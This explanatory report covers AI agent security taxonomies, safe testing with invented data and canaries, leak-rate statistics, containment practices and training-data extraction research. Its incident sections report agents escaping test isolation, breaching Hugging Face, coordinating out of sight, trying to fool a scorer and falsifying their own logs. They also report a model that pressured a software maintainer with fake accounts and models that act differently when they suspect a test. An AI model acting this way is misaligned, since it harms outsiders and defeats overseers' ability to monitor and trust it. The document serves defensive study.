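*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) goes further in combining the two fields. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, along with 25 categories of harmful content. It combines them because an attacker may cause both kinds of harm at once, for example by using a prompt injection to get past a content filter while also extracting private data. In many companies one team handles offensive output and another handles intrusions, so neither would see the whole attack.

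Chang and colleagues also rate the other schemes on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme gets more than one. This is not surprising, because Cisco sells AI security products and chose the dimensions. Cisco's "no" for ATLAS on agents and tools looks plainly wrong, because the catalogue already included a batch of agent techniques at the time of the rating in December 2025. Nguyen and colleagues, who scored an older release, rated ATLAS the best of the sixteen on the exploitation of trust between agents. Because the two assessments differ so much, a buyer should probably check the catalogue directly.

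### Common criticisms and how well the replies work

One fair criticism of the taxonomies is that a hijacked agent belongs in several entries at once. MITRE deliberately lists a technique under every tactic it can serve. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where readers only see the same weakness twice, but it is a problem for statistics because two analysts may classify the same incident differently. OWASP and one of the leaders of its own list, for example, disagreed on how to classify the Replit database deletion. Publishing the facts of each case along with the label would let others reclassify it.

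OWASP's Top 10s rank risks across the industry, and ATLAS doesn't rank them, so neither ranks the risks of a particular system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) argues that existing frameworks lack key parts of a risk assessment for agents, and scores each agent on twelve dimensions. It treats some dimensions as critical, so that averaging can't hide a high risk on one of them. This is sensible, because an agent that can delete the customer database would otherwise look fairly safe if it scored as low risk on the other eleven dimensions.

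Severity scores also disagree, however. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rated flaws in agents' add-on skills in two ways. One was CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. In the other, a language model judged the flaws on five dimensions suited to agents, including how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it. Memory poisoning ranked highest under both methods, with a mean CVSS score of 4.54. Data exposure scored only 1.84 and supply chain flaws 2.30, both low on the CVSS scale, but the agent-specific method rated both as suspicious.

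That gap matters because a company that fixes flaws in order of CVSS score would leave data exposure until last. This is probably the wrong order for an assistant with access to customer records. The agent-specific score may also be wrong, since it depends on a model's judgement, but it at least accounts for the consequences of an action.

Some taxonomies list real and hypothetical threats together, and the 193 items in the multi-agent comparison are an extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues state that their threats are plausible but not necessarily confirmed in any product or real attack. Listing such threats is reasonable when the technology is new, because defenders who waited for confirmed attacks would always be behind. But a long list of plausible threats can distract defenders from the few that attackers use.

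MITRE's maturity labels are the best guide so far to the evidence behind each technique, but people still misread that evidence. For example, Akto says every ATLAS technique traces back to something that actually happened, which is true only if laboratory experiments count. OWASP's lists have no equivalent label, so readers have to look up the cited cases.

Mitigations such as "validate plans" or "apply least privilege" are so vague that they give an auditor little to check. The governance documents in the comparison show this problem most clearly. The US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework received only a moderate score on each of the 79 risks it addressed, because it sets out what an organisation must be accountable for but gives no technical controls.

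Others can still adapt general advice to each type of system, as NIST's planned overlays are meant to do. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SAFE-AI, a companion report to ATLAS, already links ATLAS's threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53. MITRE (2026) is also preparing code that rehearses attacks on a company's chatbot and lets the tester swap in different models. It plans to connect this code to Caldera, its existing tool for automated attack exercises. Such rehearsals would test a mitigation in the system where it has to work, which *AgentCanary*'s results suggest is necessary.

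Until more of this is available, a company can write its own tests. For the office assistant, "apply least privilege" could become "when the assistant is answering one customer, its database account cannot open any other customer's record". A tester can then try to open a hundred other customers' records, and the control fails if any of them opens. "Detect suspicious behaviour" is much harder to turn into a test, because someone must first decide what counts as suspicious and how many false alarms are acceptable.

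### When no attacker caused the harm

Now suppose the office assistant confuses two customers with the same surname and sends one of them the other's record. The leak is the same as before, but no stranger tricked the assistant. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy classify attacks, so they have no category for this event. It could fall under OWASP's tool misuse category (ASI02), which covers harmful use of legitimate tools with or without an attacker.

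OWASP's main entry for more serious cases, rogue agents (ASI10), covers both drifting and compromised agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) separates the two. Its "SI control incidents" include only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, which excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately planted in the model.

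The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. A control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

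OWASP's broader category is practical in an emergency. If the office assistant starts emailing records to strangers, the company should cut off its access immediately, whether the cause is a malicious email or a fault in the model. Many preventive measures, such as narrow database permissions, are also the same for both causes.

Putting attacks and an assistant's own misbehavior under one "security" heading makes it harder for the company to prevent a repeat. Filtering emails won't help if the assistant misbehaves without malicious input, and retraining the model may waste money if one stolen credential caused the whole incident. The shared heading may also lead investigators to look for an intruder who doesn't exist. If public statistics combine the two causes, nobody can tell from them whether agents are becoming less reliable or attackers more active.

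The agencies' definition avoids this by making the cause part of the category. Developers would know to look at training, instructions and oversight, and a government could track how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no control incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Counting near-misses, which a list of attacks would not include, could reveal a problem before anyone is harmed.

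But applying the definition requires knowledge that a company may not have at first. An investigator who finds no malicious text might conclude that the agent acted alone, then discover weeks later that a web page the agent had read contained an injection. The incident would move from one category to the other even though the harm was the same. Companies may also have an incentive to blame an unknown attacker, if that is less embarrassing than admitting their agent ignored its limits.

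Some cases have mixed causes. An injected instruction might ask the assistant for one record, and the assistant might send the whole database because it misjudged what would be helpful. The attacker directed the disclosure but not its scale. An operator's instruction can also be ambiguous. If an employee tells the assistant to "clear the backlog" and it deletes unanswered emails, people could argue about whether anyone directed the deletion. The definition helps a little because it includes limits that the operator only implied, and few operators would want customers' emails deleted unread.

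The agencies' scheme accommodates groups of agents more easily than OWASP's does. The agencies' definition refers to "one or more" agents, so it can cover harm that several agents produced together even if none of them was compromised. OWASP's rogue agents entry describes an individual agent that has drifted or been taken over, so an investigator using it would look for one faulty agent even though each agent may have followed its instructions.

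A company can use more than one scheme in its own records, with one field for what the agent did and another for who directed it, and "unknown" as a permitted answer. The office assistant's company could then revoke the database credentials on the first day and fill in the cause after it has read the emails.

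## How can an agent be tested without putting real data at risk?

Suppose the company wants to check whether a hostile email can make its office assistant send out another customer's record. Testing on a copy of the live customer database would be quickest, but if the email works, the assistant discloses a real person's details to a tester who has no right to see them. This is a real breach, and the company may have to report it, depending on the country and the data.

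Even a test in which nothing leaks creates copies of the records, and deleting the test database doesn't remove them. The application may log the text it passes to the model, including any record the assistant opened. The assistant may save a note about the customer in long-term memory. The provider that hosts the model may keep requests for a while, and if the testers use a second model to judge the replies, its provider receives the records too. Testers also paste examples into bug reports.

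Removing the names from real records gives only limited protection. A postcode and a list of past orders can be enough to identify someone, and a program that blanks out only the name field will miss the names and illnesses that customers often mention in the body of an email.

Investigators also risk exposing real data when they analyse evidence. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff needed a language model to help analyse more than 17,000 logged events, some of which referred to stolen credentials. Commercial models refused much of the material because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team switched to a model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials from leaving the company.

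### Invented customers and simulated tools

The company can avoid most of this by making everything in the test disposable, starting with the records. A script can invent a few hundred customers with names, addresses and orders. A made-up email address may belong to a real person, so the script can use domain names such as example.com, which the internet's standards body reserves for this purpose. A message accidentally sent outside the test then reaches nobody.

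The assistant also needs throwaway accounts for its mailbox and database, with no rights anywhere else. If the test reused the live machine account, a hijacked assistant could open the real database. The keys to the throwaway accounts should expire within hours, and the company should be able to revoke them immediately. Some keys are worth stealing even in a test with invented customers, such as the key to the company's paid model service, which should have a low spending limit.

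Finally, the company can simulate the tools. A simulated mail tool accepts the assistant's message, reports it as sent, and stores it in a file for the testers. The assistant receives the same response as usual, but nothing leaves the test. However, this tests only the model, not the real mail program, which might have its own bug that sends replies to the wrong person. A separate test with the real program and two throwaway mailboxes would check for such bugs.

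### How markers reveal a leak

A marker, also called a canary or honeytoken, is a unique string that testers plant in the data to recognise and trace a leak. For example, each invented customer might have a random sixteen-character order reference. Software then searches everything the assistant sends out, including attachments and its requests to other tools. Such a string is extremely unlikely to appear by chance, so a match shows which record the text came from.

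A match isn't always a leak, because the assistant may properly quote a customer's order reference back to that customer. The software therefore has to check whether the marker belongs to the recipient of the message.

Using different markers in different places also helps trace a leak to its source. Suppose the same customer has one marker in the database and another in a note in the assistant's memory. If only the marker from memory turns up in a reply to someone else, narrowing the database account's permissions won't fix the problem, and the company should look at how it separates sessions.

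Counting markers can miss leaks, because the assistant might send out a customer's address without the order reference, or translate or summarise the record. The count is therefore a minimum. Testers can get closer to the true number by making the sensitive details themselves distinctive, for example with an invented street name, and by reading a sample of the replies that had no match.

Testers can also use a credential as a marker by planting a key that grants no access but raises an alarm when anyone tries it. The alarm shows that the key leaked and that a person or agent tried to use it.

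### AgentDojo and FinBot

Researchers have built shared tests in much the same way. AgentDojo, an early one that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a team messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, all with invented data. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and pairs them with attackers' goals to create 629 security test cases. In each case, the agent comes across an injected instruction in a tool's output while working on the user's task.

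After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment, for example to see whether any fake money has moved. This avoids relying on a second model's judgement, which an injection might also corrupt.

AgentDojo measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack. The company should measure both too, because an assistant that refused to open any email would have a perfect security score but couldn't do tasks that require reading email. Researchers have since used AgentDojo to compare defences.

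In January 2025, NIST's centre for AI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, added more serious attack goals to the benchmark, including running harmful code and extracting data in bulk. *AgentCanary* later tested different agent frameworks as well as different models. Neither fully prevents developers from tuning their products to a public benchmark. A company that wants to know how well its own assistant resists attacks needs private test cases based on the emails it receives.

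OWASP's FinBot simulates a finance assistant that handles suppliers' invoices, so people can practice attacking an agent without risking real money. Players try to make it break its rules, for example by approving an invoice it should reject. A development team can learn a lot from this about how agents fail, but it can't use FinBot's failure rate to estimate its own product's.

OWASP treats testing as work to be done throughout an agent's life cycle. That makes sense because a test result applies only to the version tested, and a new model, tool or instruction can change the result.

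### What a leak rate means

Say the company prepares 300 test emails, each written to obtain another invented customer's record. The assistant handles each email once, with its memory cleared between emails, and markers reach the wrong person in 6 runs. The measured leak rate is 6/300, or 2%.

An attacker can raise the chance of a leak by sending more than one email. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt causes a leak. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

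| Attempts | Leak rate of 2% | Leak rate of 1% | Leak rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 18% |

With a leak rate of 2%, someone who sends 50 emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one record. If each leak can expose only one record, the company might tolerate this as long as it notices and blocks the sender early. If one leak could expose the whole database, even the figures in the last column would be alarming.

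The 2% is an estimate from 6 leaks in 300 runs, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one leak would be about 30% at the low end of that interval and 89% at the high end, so reporting only the 64% would be too precise.

If the company had found no leaks in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At a leak rate of *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.01. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so testers can rule out anything much above 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

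Small tests are also poor at showing whether a fix worked. Suppose the company narrows a permission, repeats the 300 runs and finds 2 leaks instead of 6. Even if the fix had done nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, more than a quarter of the time. A better test is to check directly whether the database now blocks access to other customers' records, since a permission, unlike a model, should give the same result every time.

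### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks can break both assumptions.

Some kinds of email may work much better than others. Suppose 10% of the test emails use an approach that succeeds one time in five, and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 2%. But if each attacker picks one approach at random and repeats it 50 times, only about 10% of them get a record, rather than 64%, because only those who pick the successful approach can get one, and they are almost certain to. The company should look at which emails caused its six leaks. If they were all of one kind, it may have a single weakness that it can fix.

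An attacker who learns from each reply can improve later attempts and succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the assistant keeps its memory between emails, an early email can also make a later one more likely to work. But a company that blocks a sender after the first suspicious message may prevent the other 49 attempts. Testers can measure these effects by sending sequences of emails and counting how many sequences end in a leak.

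More runs don't help much if they are all alike. Testing the assistant on ten emails, thirty times each, can show how consistently it handles those emails, but gives little evidence of how it would handle others.

### Isolation and the ten US practices

NSA (2026) associates incidents in which agents exceed their limits with data exfiltration, unauthorised network activity and break-ins to other systems. Using invented data addresses only the first of these harms, so the test also has to be isolated from all other systems and networks.

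In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for testing agents without putting real data at risk. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on such test environments. The last column of the table applies each practice to the office assistant.

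| Stage | Practice | In a test of the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Use a disposable machine, mailbox and database with no route to the live ones |
| | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Rehearse a test that goes wrong; decide who may stop it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Search outgoing data for markers; raise an alarm at any blocked connection |
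| | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Send a marker out on purpose to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy the logs before destroying the machine |
| | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the run and revoke its keys |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Find the gap, close it and test that it is closed |
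| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell any outsider whom the test reached |
| | 9. Notify government | Know in advance which authority to contact |
| | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what failed, so that others can check for it |

For technical controls, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The company would create a new virtual machine for each run and destroy it afterwards, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can influence the next run. The agencies also want testers to look for places where an agent could leave a note for itself or another agent.

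Where possible, a strict allowlist should limit network access to permitted destinations and block everything else. Any traffic the test needs should go through a monitored gateway. In a fully simulated test, the office assistant may need to reach only the service that hosts its model.

The agencies also recommend a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, and software that automatically enforces a policy on what to do in defined situations. For example, the policy might end the run as soon as the assistant sends a marker to an address outside the test, without waiting for a person. The stop mechanism has to run outside the test machine, because an agent that has taken over the machine could interfere with anything on it.

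One run might then go like this:

1. A script creates the machine, the invented customers with their markers, and a key that expires in an hour.
2. The testers confirm that a connection to a forbidden address fails and that the alarm goes off.
3. The assistant receives one test email and deals with it using the simulated tools.
4. Software on another machine compares the markers in outgoing messages with their recipients.
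5. The script revokes the key, saves the logs and destroys the machine.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but the agencies advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The AI systems should run these attacks only where an agent that strays from its task couldn't harm critical systems.

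In step 5, revoking the key is safer than deleting the test machine's copy, because an agent may have stored another copy elsewhere. Deleting the invented records is less urgent. The company can keep logs of them for as long as an investigation takes, which would be awkward with real customers' data. It should still delete them eventually, if only so that nobody mistakes an invented customer for a real one.

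Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor the agents in a test. According to the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relying only on AI monitoring is close to normal practice in the industry because people can't read so much data. Markers help because an ordinary text search can check millions of messages for them.

Most companies won't need all ten practices at full strength for an assistant that can only read mail, look up records and write replies, but that doesn't hold for agents that can run their own code. It is also unsettled who is responsible for what when one company runs the assistant and another hosts its model. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as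 a subject for future work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The benchmark, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. The strings were worthless outside the test, so no customer's data was at stake.

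OpenAI (2026) states that the agents had no direct internet access and were meant to reach only an internal service for installing software packages. That service was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to get online and to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work alone.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The agents also used other people's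 accounts on four other services.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Either way, a test should let an agent report that it cannot do a task, so the office assistant should be able to answer "I can't find that order."

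The case shows that invented data protects only the tester's own customers. Outsiders depend on the test environment's isolation, and OpenAI's environment had a weak point in the one channel it allowed. An allowlist limits where an agent can connect but doesn't secure the permitted services, so testers have to treat those services as part of the boundary. When a test needs software packages, it would be safer to copy them in beforehand and then remove the connection.

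Several of the ten practices address things that went wrong. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't understand the significance of either. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its evaluations. By 8 July agents were online again. The seventh practice requires verifying containment before resuming, which might have revealed that the route to the internet was still open.

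OpenAI also had systems that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its evaluations on 20 July.

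The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a good reason to count markers on a separate machine, using the data that actually left, instead of the agent's own log.

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation so that one compromised service should not be enough to give an agent internet access. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

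OpenAI also found that when it gave the models the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure in this benchmark fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A test without the usual safeguards, including one that measures leaks, can show what a model is capable of, but it may greatly overstate how often the finished product misbehaves. The office assistant's company should test the version it plans to use, with its real instructions, and perhaps run a second test without them to see how much the assistant's behavior depends on them.

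### An open test environment

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in the same month had a simpler cause. AISI was testing the ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

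In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI has since improved its isolation and monitoring, and now says test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from tests and broken into real organisations' systems during the summer. Many researchers at AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

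In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents trying to escape will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat. Her view seems right for tests in which an agent has a working computer and days to look for flaws. The office assistant's company is in a better position because it can leave out the computer and give the agent only three simulated functions, so the agent has much less it could use to escape.

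### Invented data can be too tidy

Invented customers tend to write clear emails about one thing, while real customers forward long threads, attach photographs of receipts, and sometimes have the same surname or address as another customer. An assistant that never confuses two invented customers may still confuse two real ones, so a low leak rate on tidy data may be misleading.

The company could ask the staff who answer the mail to write test emails that resemble the real ones in length and subject without copying any text. It might instead train a model on old emails to generate new ones, but the model can reproduce passages from those emails, so real customers' details could end up in the test.

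No test fully reproduces the conditions of real use, but markers can partly make up for this once the assistant is in use. The company could add a few invented customers to the live database and set an alarm to go off whenever their details leak. No genuine request should involve these customers. The alarm can't prevent the first leak, and it may miss leaks that involve only real records.

### Models may notice a test

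The Five Eyes agencies noted that some agents behave differently when they seem to be under evaluation. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured leak rate too low. This change in behavior may also be getting harder to spot. Pre-release model tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

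Suspecting a simulation can also make a model less careful. AISI investigated the July incident by rerunning the evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

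Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a leak during testing as important evidence even if the model wrote that the customer was obviously invented. A model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could leak a real customer's data.

Some of the precautions make it easier for the assistant to recognise a test. An address at example.com is safe but conspicuous, and so is a random string in the middle of a customer's record. The company could register an ordinary-looking domain for the invented customers and use markers that resemble its normal order numbers. It could also run the same emails with obviously fake data and with realistic data, and compare the leak rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the realistic version is probably the better guide to how the assistant will handle real customers' data.

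## How often can training data be extracted from language models?

A model trained on old customer emails can leak real customers' details in everyday use as well as in tests. The company would run this risk if it fine-tuned (further trained) the office assistant's model on its past correspondence. Published extraction rates range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because models and data differ and partly because researchers measure different things.

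### Three different measurements

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data, and extraction means getting the model to output them. Most studies measure discoverable extraction, in which researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues with the original ending. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks for the other 50. This method suits developers checking their own models, because they have the training data.

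An outsider usually doesn't have the training data, so other studies measure how much someone can recover without it. This is closer to a real attack, and it usually gives lower figures. The outsider also has to work out which outputs are really training data.

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester normally has the record already, so the model reveals no new text, but the result can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, learning that someone's file was included would reveal that they had been a patient there.

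A high membership inference score doesn't show that a record can be extracted. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested membership inference and extraction on the same kind of data in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one membership inference method scored above 0.96 in several models at telling training records from unseen ones. In a related set of runs, it scored only 0.54 at predicting which records the model would reproduce. A company that wants to know whether its model will output customers' details therefore has to test for that directly.

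### Early results

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that querying OpenAI's GPT-2 was enough to recover names, phone numbers and email addresses, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. GPT-2 was a research model with little safety training. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

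Researchers have since extracted whole books. They also compare their results more carefully with what a model can produce without memorisation. Some developers now publish memorisation rates for their own models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports lower rates than those of earlier Gemma models and no personal information in the memorised outputs. The models may still have memorised some personal information at a rate too low for the test to detect.

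By some earlier estimates, models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that these are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures, so readers can infer little from them about any one passage.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can complete a common phrase such as "Thank you for your" without having memorised it from a particular document. Researchers therefore usually require a match with the training data of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a long match by chance.

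In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the length of the ending a model must complete matters when testing for memorisation. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written later. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

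This standard is hard to apply to personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, which are much shorter than 50 tokens. Researchers need another way to rule out guesses, such as comparing real details with invented ones that the model has never seen.

### One try or many

The standard test also gives the model only one try, in which it always picks the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a memorised passage. In one of its examples, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage's ending. It ranked the true 37th token second, so it picked a different one and diverged from the passage.

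Chat products often choose at random among the more probable tokens instead. The same model would then reproduce the whole ending 16.2% of the time. A user who asks repeatedly would probably get the ending, even though it counts as not extractable under the standard test.

Probabilistic extraction therefore asks whether the model would output a passage at least once in *n* samples with probability at least *p*. The calculation has two steps:

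1. Find the chance *q* that one sample reproduces the passage, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, *q* is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.
2. Use the formula for repeated attempts to find the number of samples needed, *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*). In this example, an even chance of seeing the passage takes about 135 samples, and a 90% chance takes about 446.

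Researchers don't have to generate all those samples, because running the model once over the true passage gives every probability they need.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 examples from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the energy company. The 2.8-billion-parameter version of the model Pythia had a single-try rate of 1.3% and a rate of 9.04% with unlimited samples. For the 12-billion version, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. In a similar test on emails the smaller model had never seen, the model rarely reproduced them even after hundreds of thousands of samples, so chance explains little of the gap between the single-try and unlimited rates.

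A single try can also overstate the risk. If an attacker wants to be 99.9% sure of getting a passage, the extraction rate for the smaller Pythia model stays below 1.3% until the attacker takes more than 169 samples. Limiting how often each user can query a model could therefore reduce extraction, although an attacker with many accounts might get around the limit.

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B on a single try, but a lower rate with repeated sampling. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

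### Books in open-weight models

Books are useful for studying memorisation because researchers can check long passages against the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 50-token passage endings at small intervals through each book, and counted an ending as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it.

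Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of *1984* could be extracted from the same model. Most of the 200 books tested were closer to the novel *Sandman Slim*, of which less than 0.4% could be extracted.

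The tests used actual text from throughout the book, so these shares don't mean that anyone could get the whole text at once. For *Harry Potter*, however, the team also generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book from only its first few words.

The amount of text that can be extracted also depends on how much of the original the model is given. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. Longer contexts did not have the same effect on a book published after the model's training, where the only extractable text was the copyright notice and popular quotations. The extra context therefore seems to have revealed memorised text rather than made text easier to predict in general.

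Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a model can memorise far more text than can practically be extracted from it. They estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gives those passages higher probabilities than anything in a comparable book it wasn't trained on. But only 12.3% of the book would be almost certain to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Some of the rest is so improbable that sampling it could take longer than the age of the universe.

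### Books in production models

Commercial models have refusals and output filters that might stop them from reproducing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening from each book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

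| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The table doesn't show which model memorises most, because the team used different settings for each model and reported its best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive method recovered more of the text. The 4% figure, which still amounts to about 3,200 words, therefore partly measures how well the refusals worked.

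*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Although the team chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. These models are now more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made GPT-4o reproduce passages from books that the ordinary version would only paraphrase, and that some fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the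 book contains. The models also received detailed summaries that could reveal some of the wording.

Cooper is a co-author of the rival book studies, but the criticism is convincing. Many five-word phrases are common English, and the study had no control group of books that the models had never seen. He accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

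### Email addresses and phone numbers

The rates for personal details in pretrained models are mostly much lower. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models on real email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each detail, the largest model (13 billion parameters) produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. With prompts based on associated details such as the owner's name, it produced about 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers.

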